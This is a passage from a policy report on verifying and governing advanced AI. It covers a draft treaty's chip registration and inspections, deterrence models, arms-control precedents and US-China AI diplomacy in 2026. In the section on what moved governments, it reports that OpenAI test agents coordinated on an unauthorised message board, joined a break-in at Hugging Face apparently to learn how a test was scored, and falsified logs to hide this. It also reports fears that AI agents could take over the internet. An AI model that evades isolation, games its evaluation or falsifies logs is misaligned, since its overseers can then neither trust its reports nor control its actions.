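Verification would start with declarations. Under the draft, each member has 120 days to register its large clusters, including the type, number and location of their chips, and must update the register every 90 days. Governments could begin this now, because it requires laws and paperwork but no new technology. Sales records would help them check the declarations, because few companies make advanced chips or the equipment to produce them. TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns.

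Older chips are a bigger problem than new ones. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. China is also building its own chip industry, which is harder for foreign governments to monitor.

Inspectors would next confirm that the declared chips are where their owners claim, and intelligence agencies would look for undeclared ones. Large data centres are easy to find because they need a lot of electricity and cooling. The table gives the draft's timetable for finding and registering clusters. Its power figures cover only the chips, at 700 watts each.

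| Cluster size, in H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 megawatts | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 7 megawatts | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 700 kilowatts | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 70 kilowatts | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 11 kilowatts | 2 years | Year 2 |

Intelligence agencies can probably already find clusters of about 10,000 H100s. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether agencies can find clusters of 1,000, and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The dates are targets that no government has tried to meet, and they assume that states prepare before the treaty begins.

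Methods for checking what the chips are doing are less developed. Inspectors could work inside data centres, install tamper-proof cameras and measure electricity use and network traffic. They could also repeat a sample of the declared computations to see whether the results match. Training currently requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does, so slow connections between chips could block large training runs while still allowing finished models to run.

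Remote checks would be less intrusive, but today's chips are not secure enough for them. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that can resist covert tampering by a capable state, though weaker versions would be possible within months. As of November 2025, they knew of no significant progress since that estimate. They expected that adding such mechanisms to existing chips could take another one or two years. Until the technology is ready, the draft agreement would require either on-site inspectors or chips that stay switched off.

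Even reliable checks on training might not be enough if existing models could do much of the work of AI research, because a developer could then use permitted models to do banned research. Scher and colleagues judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable of this. AI companies have since used their models more in research, so inspectors might also have to monitor what people use the models for. Nobody knows how reliable such monitoring would be, and it would expose far more private and commercial information than checks on training.

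*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers a more ambitious technical solution, in which each AI chip would come with a security processor in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could prove what the chip had done or stop it from doing something forbidden. This would work between rivals only if neither could hide a back door in the design. Fear of a back door is realistic, since many people believe the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened an encryption standard.

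The United States and China could design the processor together and justify each choice to the other. If they did not trust each other enough for that, each could supply its own processor, and the chip would lock if the two processors gave different results. The duplication might raise the added cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

Factories would need supervision too. The report proposes that inspectors take a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000 and examine it in great detail. If an attacker had slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of catching at least one would be

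1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 63%

An attacker training a large model in secret would need many such devices and would run a serious risk of being caught. But stealing a powerful model might require only one compromised device, and sampling would have a 0.1% chance of catching it. Sampling is therefore useful against secret training, but the system would have to depend on other defences against theft.

To find hidden data centres, inspectors could visit places with unusual electricity use, including aluminium smelters that might conceal one, and question the engineers who install cooling systems. The draft offers asylum to people who report violations, and to their families, because a secret project would involve many people, some of whom might also fear superintelligence.

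The draft also provides for inspections of suspected sites within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But the council must approve each one by consensus, so the American or Chinese government could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues based this part of the draft, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council votes to stop it. Even so, no country has ever requested one. In practice, American and Chinese leaders would depend heavily on their own spies, and might treat a veto as a sign of guilt.

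Responding to a violation is the least certain step, because it depends on political will and speed. A state accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If it expelled the inspectors from a site with 100,000 H100s, it could pass the legal limit in under three hours and complete a training run 100 times the limit in less than 12 days. Passing the limit would not by itself produce superintelligence, but other members would have little time to decide what to do. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the world's AI chips and the industry that makes them, which could give members a decade or more of warning, but chose to keep the chips because of the benefits of existing AI.

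### How detection changes the gain from cheating

Verification can work without catching every violation, as long as states expect to do worse by cheating than by complying. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* models when states would keep an agreement and finds that agreements could be stable under reasonable assumptions. It compares agreements that only detect violations with agreements in which the chips themselves enforce the rules.

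A simple example, separate from that model, shows the effect of detection. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 1 to a state, a catastrophe is worth 0, and keeping the agreement is worth 0.7. A state that cheats without being noticed is certain to win, but has a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, so it expects 0.8. Without verification, cheating therefore pays. Now suppose that the rival detects the cheating with probability d, after which both states race with equal chances and the same 20% risk. Let v be the value of a safe defeat. The cheat then expects

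0.8(1 − d) + 0.8d(1 + v)/2

If defeat is as bad as catastrophe, v is 0 and this becomes 0.8 − 0.4d, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection is above 25%. If defeat is halfway between victory and catastrophe, v is 0.5 and the expression becomes 0.8 − 0.2d, so the chance of detection must be above 50% to deter cheating. Detection is less of a deterrent in this case because losing the race that follows would be less bad.

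The model in *International Security Applications* treats defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. In the example, this assumption exaggerates both how well detection deters cheating and how much danger an honest state faces. If its rival cheats unnoticed, the honest state's expected payoff is 0 when v is 0, but 0.4 when v is 0.5. A more realistic model could therefore show that states need better detection to deter cheating but have less to fear from signing.

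Punishment can make up for weak detection. If sanctions or sabotage leave a detected cheat another 0.2 worse off, the required chance of detection falls from 50% back to 25% in the case with v = 0.5. Chips that enforce the rules also help, because an attempt to cheat may fail even if nobody notices it.

All these figures assume that each government knows how likely it is to be caught. A government that overestimates its own secrecy may cheat anyway. An insular government may be especially prone to this if it has expelled the foreigners who could have shown it how much they already knew.

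### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned an entire class of weapons but did not require routine inspections. The Soviet Union helped draft it and then secretly expanded its own programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

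Member states later tried to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. It argued that the inspections would not catch cheats and would expose military and commercial secrets. American AI companies and the Chinese government could make the same argument against AI inspections.

AI research resembles biology in that a small team can do important work in an ordinary building, with skills and equipment that serve both legal and illegal purposes. Thieves can copy a trained model more easily than they can steal a virus. A ban on AI research without inspections would therefore invite cheating like the Soviet biological weapons program, and even with inspections it would be the weakest part of the MIRI draft. The Soviet case also supports the draft's protection for whistleblowers, since a defector revealed work that satellites could not detect.

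### The INF Treaty

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. For thirteen years, inspectors could visit missile sites at short notice. They also watched the gates of one factory in each country around the clock and could weigh and sometimes X-ray vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the factories.

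The inspections ended in 2001. The United States later accused Russia of secretly developing a banned missile and testing it from 2008. Russia denied this, and the United States left the treaty in 2019. The timing of the alleged violation fits the view that inspections deter cheating, although relations between the two countries had also become much worse by then.

Large data centres and chip factories, like missile bases and missile factories, are expensive, hard to hide and few in number. Inspectors at a chip factory's gate could count the chips that leave. But under the INF Treaty a single banned missile proved a violation, whereas under most AI proposals a chip is legal until someone uses it for a forbidden purpose. Inspectors would therefore have to see inside data centres. The INF Treaty did not require such access even at missile factories. A complete ban on AI chips would be easier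 to check, but the world would give up much more than one type of missile.

Undetected cheating could also be more dangerous under an AI agreement than under the treaty Reagan and Gorbachev signed. Both superpowers kept thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few hidden missiles would not have left either defenceless. A state that discovered too late that its rival had built superintelligence might have no such reserve. It would need more certainty before signing than Reagan or Gorbachev did, but AI verification currently provides less.

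The INF Treaty also shows how much governments' willingness to accept inspection can change. Soviet leaders had long rejected foreign inspectors as spies, but Gorbachev reversed this policy within a few years of taking office. Washington had demanded the right to inspect almost anywhere, then reduced its demands in 1987 once Moscow seemed ready to agree, partly because Soviet inspectors would have gained the same access to American sites. A government can therefore call for strict verification while it expects a refusal and become less keen when its own factories or AI companies would be inspected too.

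## What governments have agreed on AI so far

Governments have issued statements of concern, commissioned scientific assessments and tested some models together, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a way of warning each other of accidents. Very little of this is binding. No agreement between the leading AI powers limits how capable an AI system may become, and no government has opened its AI projects to foreign inspectors the way Reagan and Gorbachev opened their missile bases.

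### Statements of concern

Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. They promised only to keep cooperating. Three more summits have followed.

| Summit | Main statement | United States | Britain | China |
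|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Dangers of the most capable models | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers' plan for severe-risk thresholds | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | Refused | Refused | Signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Benefits of AI and voluntary cooperation | Signed | Signed | Signed |

The most specific promises came from companies. In Seoul, 16 of them, including OpenAI, Google and China's Zhipu AI, pledged to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. About a dozen companies had published such policies by spring 2025, so the pledge had some effect. But each company sets its own limits, and one that breaks its pledge faces no international penalty. The ministers hoped to have shared thresholds ready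 for the Paris summit, but none emerged there.

France gave its summit a broader theme than safety, and about 60 countries signed the closing statement. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris against paralysing AI with regulation (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*), and the United States refused to sign. Britain also refused, but it objected that the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not address national security enough. A refusal to sign is therefore a poor measure of nationalism, at least when the text is this vague.

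A country's signature is also a poor measure of cooperation. The United States could endorse the New Delhi declaration because it contained only voluntary measures. At the same summit, Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, said his government totally rejected global governance of AI. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a Chatham House paper, that better-designed summits would not remove the underlying disagreement, because the leading countries want different things.

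### Shared scientific assessment

A shared assessment of the evidence could narrow governments' disagreements about how likely humans are to lose control of advanced AI. Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned one, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. Experts nominated by about 30 governments advise on the report, but it makes no policy recommendations and is not binding. The United States backed the first full edition, in January 2025, but declined to back the second, in February 2026.

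In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 members serve as individuals and publish an assessment every year. The dialogue is an annual meeting open to all member states, with the first scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with civilian AI. Neither can impose rules, because the panel may not prescribe policy and the dialogue produces only a summary by its chairs.

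The United States opposed the panel anyway. In February 2026, 117 countries in the Assembly voted for the panel's proposed members, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. In September 2025, Kratsios had told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. That objection also covers the dialogue.

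In March 2024, less than two years before the panel vote, the United States led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors. The US position reversed after a change of president, which is hard to explain if, as realists hold, the structure of world politics determines what a government does. The earlier resolution was not binding either, so the reversal mostly means a loss of leadership and knowledge.

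Wilkinson and colleagues argue that international agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of risk. They also doubt that the UN is the right place to produce them, since it cannot override powerful states and its search for consensus tends to weaken texts. The difficulty is greater for AI because the country with the most advanced companies holds much of the information that the UN's experts need and does not support their work.

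### China's proposed organisation

China has taken the opposite position on multilateral bodies. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably with headquarters in Shanghai. Its stated aims were to help countries develop AI together, give poorer countries access to it and coordinate rules. In Shanghai a year later, Xi Jinping offered developing countries help with AI and warned that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" (The Daily Jagran, 2026). He has since proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform for BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

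These proposals would spread the technology without slowing frontier development. They would also suit China, whose companies release many open models and would gain users abroad. Joining such bodies would show that a government wants access to Chinese AI, but would be little evidence of whether it would accept limits. China's enthusiasm for international institutions also does not mean that it would accept inspection.

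### Common testing

Governments need more to test models together than to write reports, including staff, computing power and access to the models. Britain and the United States announced the first national AI safety institutes in November 2023. A year later, ten members formed an international network, which does not include China: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States.

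Members have run several joint exercises to learn how to test models reliably. Institutes give the same model the same tasks, for example in different languages, and compare their results. Participation is voluntary, and the network cannot stop a company from releasing a model that does badly. In practice, the institutes have access to unreleased models only because companies choose to grant it.

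The institutes are also small. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, less than a leading AI company spends in a week. This is a serious weakness if governments expect the institutes to check compliance with an agreement, since a developer will usually know far more about its own system than an institute does.

Politics has changed what the institutes are for. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to assess rival countries' AI and guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The network dropped "safety" from its name that December, but the United States stayed in it. So the Trump administration was willing to continue technical cooperation with friendly countries once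 it had fitted the work to national aims.

### Binding limits

The European Union's AI Act is the strongest set of binding rules that a group of states has agreed on. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including loss of control, and to report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft treaty would ban training. Developers above the EU threshold may keep building larger models as long as they manage the risks.

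The rules apply to American and Chinese companies that offer their models in Europe. Most major AI companies have agreed to follow a voluntary code that explains how to comply, so the law has probably changed some company behaviour outside Europe. Wilkinson and colleagues are sceptical about its wider influence. Other countries have not copied the law as they copied earlier European rules, France and Germany lobbied to weaken its requirements for the largest models, and the EU set aside only €1 billion to implement and enforce it.

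The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members, has drawn up a treaty that is also legally binding on states that ratify it. The United States, Britain and the EU signed it in September 2024. It commits its parties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national security and lets each state decide how to apply the rules to private companies. It does not limit the building of more powerful systems.

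### Washington and Beijing start to talk

The summits, institutes and European rules do little about the relationship between the United States and China, which matters most in the race models. In November 2023 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold official talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

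That November in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement was a political statement with no means of verification. The United States had already made the same promise in 2022, and neither country was known to be planning to let AI launch its missiles. The main gain was that China put its position on record. Little further cooperation followed, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

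Trump revived the talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where he and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested discussing American chip exports in separate meetings to create a better atmosphere.

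In September, Chinese and US teams held candid exchanges on AI during trade consultations just before Xi visited Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After the visit, the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. By China's account, as described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), the two sides could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), although the summit produced no major breakthrough.

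In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Such an exchange would bring China into common testing for the first time, at least in a modest form. Neither government has announced that the exchange has taken place.

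Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. But the incident channel seemed to have made no progress since September. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement in principle to explore such a channel, whose scope and operation were still unclear. Three days before the meeting, Washington had announced new restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips.

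### What an incident channel could do

The White House did not say which incidents the channel would cover or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested incidents it might cover. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

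How much a warning is worth depends on how hard it is to fake. Suppose that an American AI system attacks Chinese computers, and Beijing at first thinks an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. Suppose also that Washington would call after 90% of accidents, and would make a false call after 60% of deliberate attacks. By Bayes' rule, a call should raise Beijing's estimate that the attack was an accident only from 50% to

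(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 60%

If the caller had to hand over technical records that were hard to forge, false calls might follow only 10% of deliberate attacks. A call would then raise the estimate to 90%. But these records would also reveal how American systems work, so a government worried about its lead might refuse to share them. Triolo similarly thinks that how long the channel lasts depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

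In the second case, if no call came, Beijing's estimate of the chance of an accident should fall from 50% to 10%. That drop could be dangerous if Washington was silent because it did not know what had happened. Triolo says both countries would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then need to agree on a threshold for sharing the reports.

The break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, shows why the domestic rules matter. OpenAI's agents attacked the company between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. If the target had been a Chinese company, the US government could not have truthfully explained the attack for at least a week.

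### Human involvement in military decisions

The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also reached an understanding on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

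The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might cover only the decision to begin a campaign. Being involved is also a weaker requirement than being in control. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is involved, but may have no real chance to reject it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions so it can act faster than an enemy, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations.

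The evidence for the understanding comes mainly from one American official. No written statement after the talks included it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and China's published account mentioned human control of AI only in general terms. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

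If the understanding holds, it goes further than the 2024 statement, which covered only nuclear weapons. It could reduce the danger that automated systems turn a crisis into a war. But it would be even harder to verify than training runs, because a foreign inspector would have to see how an army makes decisions. There is no sign yet that either army has changed its practice.

### What moved the governments

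The first American motive was fear of what non-state actors might do with AI. In spring 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from public release to stop hackers from exploiting it. Bessent's remark about non-state actors came soon afterwards, in the week of the Beijing summit. Neither superpower wants criminals or terrorists to be able to attack its banks or power stations. The two countries can also agree more easily to restrain third parties than to restrain each other, because neither has to give up an advantage.

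The Hugging Face incident in July also raised fears about the AI systems themselves. OpenAI had been testing its agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored. According to VOA, they also falsified logs to hide their activity. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

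Trump and Xi decided to start a dialogue two months before the break-in, so those incidents cannot explain that decision. They may help explain why the September agreement dealt with incidents, whereas Bessent had emphasized non-state actors in May. But outside experts made that connection in comments to VOA, while officials gave more general reasons in public. Bessent said that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent a misunderstanding between the two systems.

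Trade also gave China reasons to cooperate on AI that had little to do with AI safety. US Treasury Secretary Bessent's talks on AI took place alongside negotiations on tariffs. At their earlier 2026 summits, Trump and Xi had extended a trade truce to 10 January 2027 and agreed on a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist quoted in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, called Trump "Xi's best option" for stopping further export controls. China's cooperation on AI might therefore end if the trade truce did.

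Rivalry limited how far the two governments could cooperate, whichever of these motives they had. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree to. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. In Stafford and Trager's model of a bargain between leader and laggard, a laggard in that position refuses to give up the race.

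### Whether progress needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argued in March 2026 that rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when the harm from inaction becomes too great to ignore. In their view, neither the United States nor China wants an enforceable treaty, smaller powers want access to the technology, and companies have more money and expertise than the governments that would regulate them. A disaster could change these incentives quickly by drawing public attention to the danger and weakening those who usually block action.

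They give several precedents. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, states agreed on international rules for nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked. The financial crisis of 2007–08 led to stricter rules for banks and to the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the world's financial system. The WannaCry attack of 2017, in which hackers used malicious software to lock computers around the world and demand payment, led governments to strengthen their cybersecurity agencies. The response to COVID-19, by contrast, was disjointed.

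The closest parallel to the incident channel is the convention that states adopted within five months of the Chernobyl accident, which required them to notify others of nuclear accidents that could cross borders. They moved that quickly partly because the IAEA had published voluntary guidelines on the subject the year before. This supports the most useful part of the Chatham House argument, that a crisis produces good rules only if people have already prepared them. The paper recommends drafting treaties in advance, agreeing on red lines, giving safety institutes formal powers in an emergency, developing ways to shut models down, and setting up private lines between diplomats and between experts.

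The claim that governments need a crisis is weaker. Three of the four cases are crises that led to new rules, so they cannot show how often crises fail to produce rules or how often governments act without a crisis. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit, though neither had done so and no disaster in space had prompted them. Wilkinson and colleagues accept that a crisis guarantees nothing and that narrow cooperation is possible without one.

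Waiting for a crisis is also a poor strategy for existential risk. Governments survived Chernobyl and the financial crash and could learn from them. If the first severe loss of control involved a superintelligence, there might be nobody left to write the rules. The strategy therefore depends on a smaller disaster coming first, one frightening enough to change policy and similar enough to the larger danger to produce useful rules. Even then, a government that blamed its rival for the accident, or concluded that only its own engineers could be trusted, might race harder to build advanced AI.

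Events since March 2026 provide a limited test. The Hugging Face break-in was a real case of AI agents acting against their developers' intentions, but it killed nobody. Within about ten weeks, the United States had agreed to an incident channel with China, but its opposition to global rules had not softened. On 1 September, at the start of a series of meetings leading up to the G20 summit of large economies, a White House official said that the United States would press the other members not to create new bodies to oversee AI. Wilkinson and colleagues could fairly reply that the incident was too small to be the kind of crisis they had in mind. But the US response suggests that a moderate scare leads governments to take the easiest available measure, and that they would accept a more demanding one only after much greater harm.

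### Bilateral deals without multilateral rules

The Trump administration expressed both of its positions in Shenzhen. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that AI was "almost completely good" but had some bad elements that needed careful management. In the same speech, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation". According to Bessent, Trump also reached the understanding with Xi on military decisions during that visit.

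In February 2026, governments met in Spain for a conference on the responsible use of military AI. Of the 85 countries present, 35 endorsed a set of principles that included human responsibility for AI weapons. The United States and China both declined, but nine months later they reportedly accepted a similar idea in a bilateral understanding. That understanding gave no other country a say in either country's armed forces, created no institution and left each of the two free to interpret it.

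A nationalist government can therefore cooperate with its main rival when the measure is narrow, does not restrict domestic companies and is easy to abandon. This counts against the simple claim that nationalism prevents cooperation on AI. Biden's government was more favourable to international institutions. It helped to found the network of safety institutes and signed the Council of Europe's treaty, but its AI diplomacy with China produced only one round of talks and one statement. Trump has opposed the UN's panel but has agreed with China to hold a dialogue and, in principle, to set up an incident channel.

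His reputation may have helped him, as Mattes and Weeks's experiments on hawks suggest. But the comparison does not isolate that effect, because AI was much more capable in 2026 than in 2024 and had begun to cause serious incidents. Biden might have reached the same or better agreements in those conditions.

None of these measures slows AI development. Bessent told CNBC that the military understanding would not affect competition between the two countries, and that American labs needed to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. In terms of the models described earlier in this report, the agreements could make accidental war less likely, but they do not change either side's incentive to race.

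The agreements also depend heavily on Trump and Xi personally. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that the two countries would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". Sun Chenghao told The Straits Times that frequent summits become valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. An incident channel with technical staff would be a small institution of this kind, but a private understanding that only one official has described would not. A new president could drop such an understanding without announcing it.

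American domestic politics could help or hinder international cooperation on AI. Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, and Zhu Feng of Nanjing University warned of renewed anti-China sentiment in Washington. Some members of Congress want much stricter limits on AI than Trump does. Democratic representative Yassamin Ansari called in November for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence.

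The next G20 summit is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and made innovation in AI one of three main themes. Canada has said it will argue for balancing innovation with public safety. The G20 cannot compel its members to do anything, but Stan notes that governments cite its agreed language when they act at home, so a sentence against new oversight bodies could still discourage governments from creating them.

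Trump and Xi expect to hold their fourth meeting of the year there, when the tariff truce will be close to expiring. For AI, the most informative result would be a practical step, such as naming an office in each capital, listing the incidents each country must report, or setting a date for the first exchange of testing methods.

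## How a national lead or isolation could lower the risk

The agreements between Washington and Beijing leave the United States free to press ahead with AI, and some people who fear a catastrophe welcome this. They think a careful country far ahead of its rivals could protect the world better than an agreement its rivals might break. Others want to keep dangerous models out of foreign hands, or fear a powerful international authority more than rivalry.

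### Time to work on safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in his 2024 essays *Situational Awareness* that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it at the critical moment to make its AI safe, while a country only just ahead would have no time to spare. He also warned that American labs guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal the lead.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues for using time in this way. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when AI models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He now supports one because AI helps to build its successors, and because of the break-in at Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was just as badly behaved but more capable could take over the entire internet.

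Amodei wants AI companies to keep improving their models, but more slowly. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states to the extent that they could verify compliance.

Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?* that Amodei would have democracies slow down only by the amount of their lead, because he expects Chinese projects to take risks that American companies are trying to avoid. Even if the Chinese projects kept control of their AI, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore supports limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, along with stronger protection against the theft and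 copying of models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its rival keeps going at full speed. If the leader stops to work on safety, it has at most six months before the rival catches up. Slowing to half speed would spread the same delay over a year. If spies steal two months' worth of work, the lead shrinks to four months, and if they steal the leader's best model, the lead almost disappears.

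Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability. That is much longer than six months, so his plan needs either a larger lead or China's cooperation.

### How large the American lead is

Estimates of the American lead over China range from about six and a half to nine months, but they measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models' release dates and finds that Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. ChinaTalk adds about two months because American companies often keep their best models private for longer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* compares scores across dozens of tests and finds that the best Chinese models match American models from six and a half months earlier.

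ChinaTalk reports that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, estimated that this alone should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP thinks Chinese companies recover about half of that lead through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

This dependence on American models could make a slowdown safer than the six-month example suggests. ChinaTalk compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who saves energy by riding behind the leader. If a rival advanced at only half its usual speed when it had nothing new to copy, a six-month lead would last for a year. American companies could also give up much of their computing power without losing the whole lead. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if it is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little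 over three. Halving American computing power for AI development would then shorten the lead by about three months, not counting any change in what China copies.

ChinaTalk also considers keeping finished models private for longer. This would give Chinese companies less to copy and American companies more time for testing. But the American companies would still be building more capable systems in private, so the delay would do little to prevent a loss of control inside a lab.

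Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he doubts that a lead in AI models would decide much. Military power also depends on factories, energy, minerals and trained people, and China might use a weaker model much more widely. His more important criticism is that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes when he discusses China that AI will obey whichever state builds it. A lead over China gives the United States no protection from its own AI unless American developers use the extra time to make it safe.

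Beijing might see a growing American lead as a reason to act before it is too late, which could increase the danger of sabotage or war. Chinese officials already object to Amodei's plan. A foreign ministry spokesman called such warnings "fearmongering", and the state-run Global Times described the essay as a "Cold War playbook" for AI, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). The plan requires the cooperation of a government it aims to hold back. In a policy paper on US-China competition, Anthropic argues that a secure lead would make China more willing to discuss safety. That is possible, but in Stafford and Trager's model of a bargain, a leader that is too far ahead loses its own reason to negotiate.

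### Fewer capable competitors

A country that cannot buy advanced chips will struggle to build a dangerous AI system, so export controls could reduce the number of competitors. Testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called access to these chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

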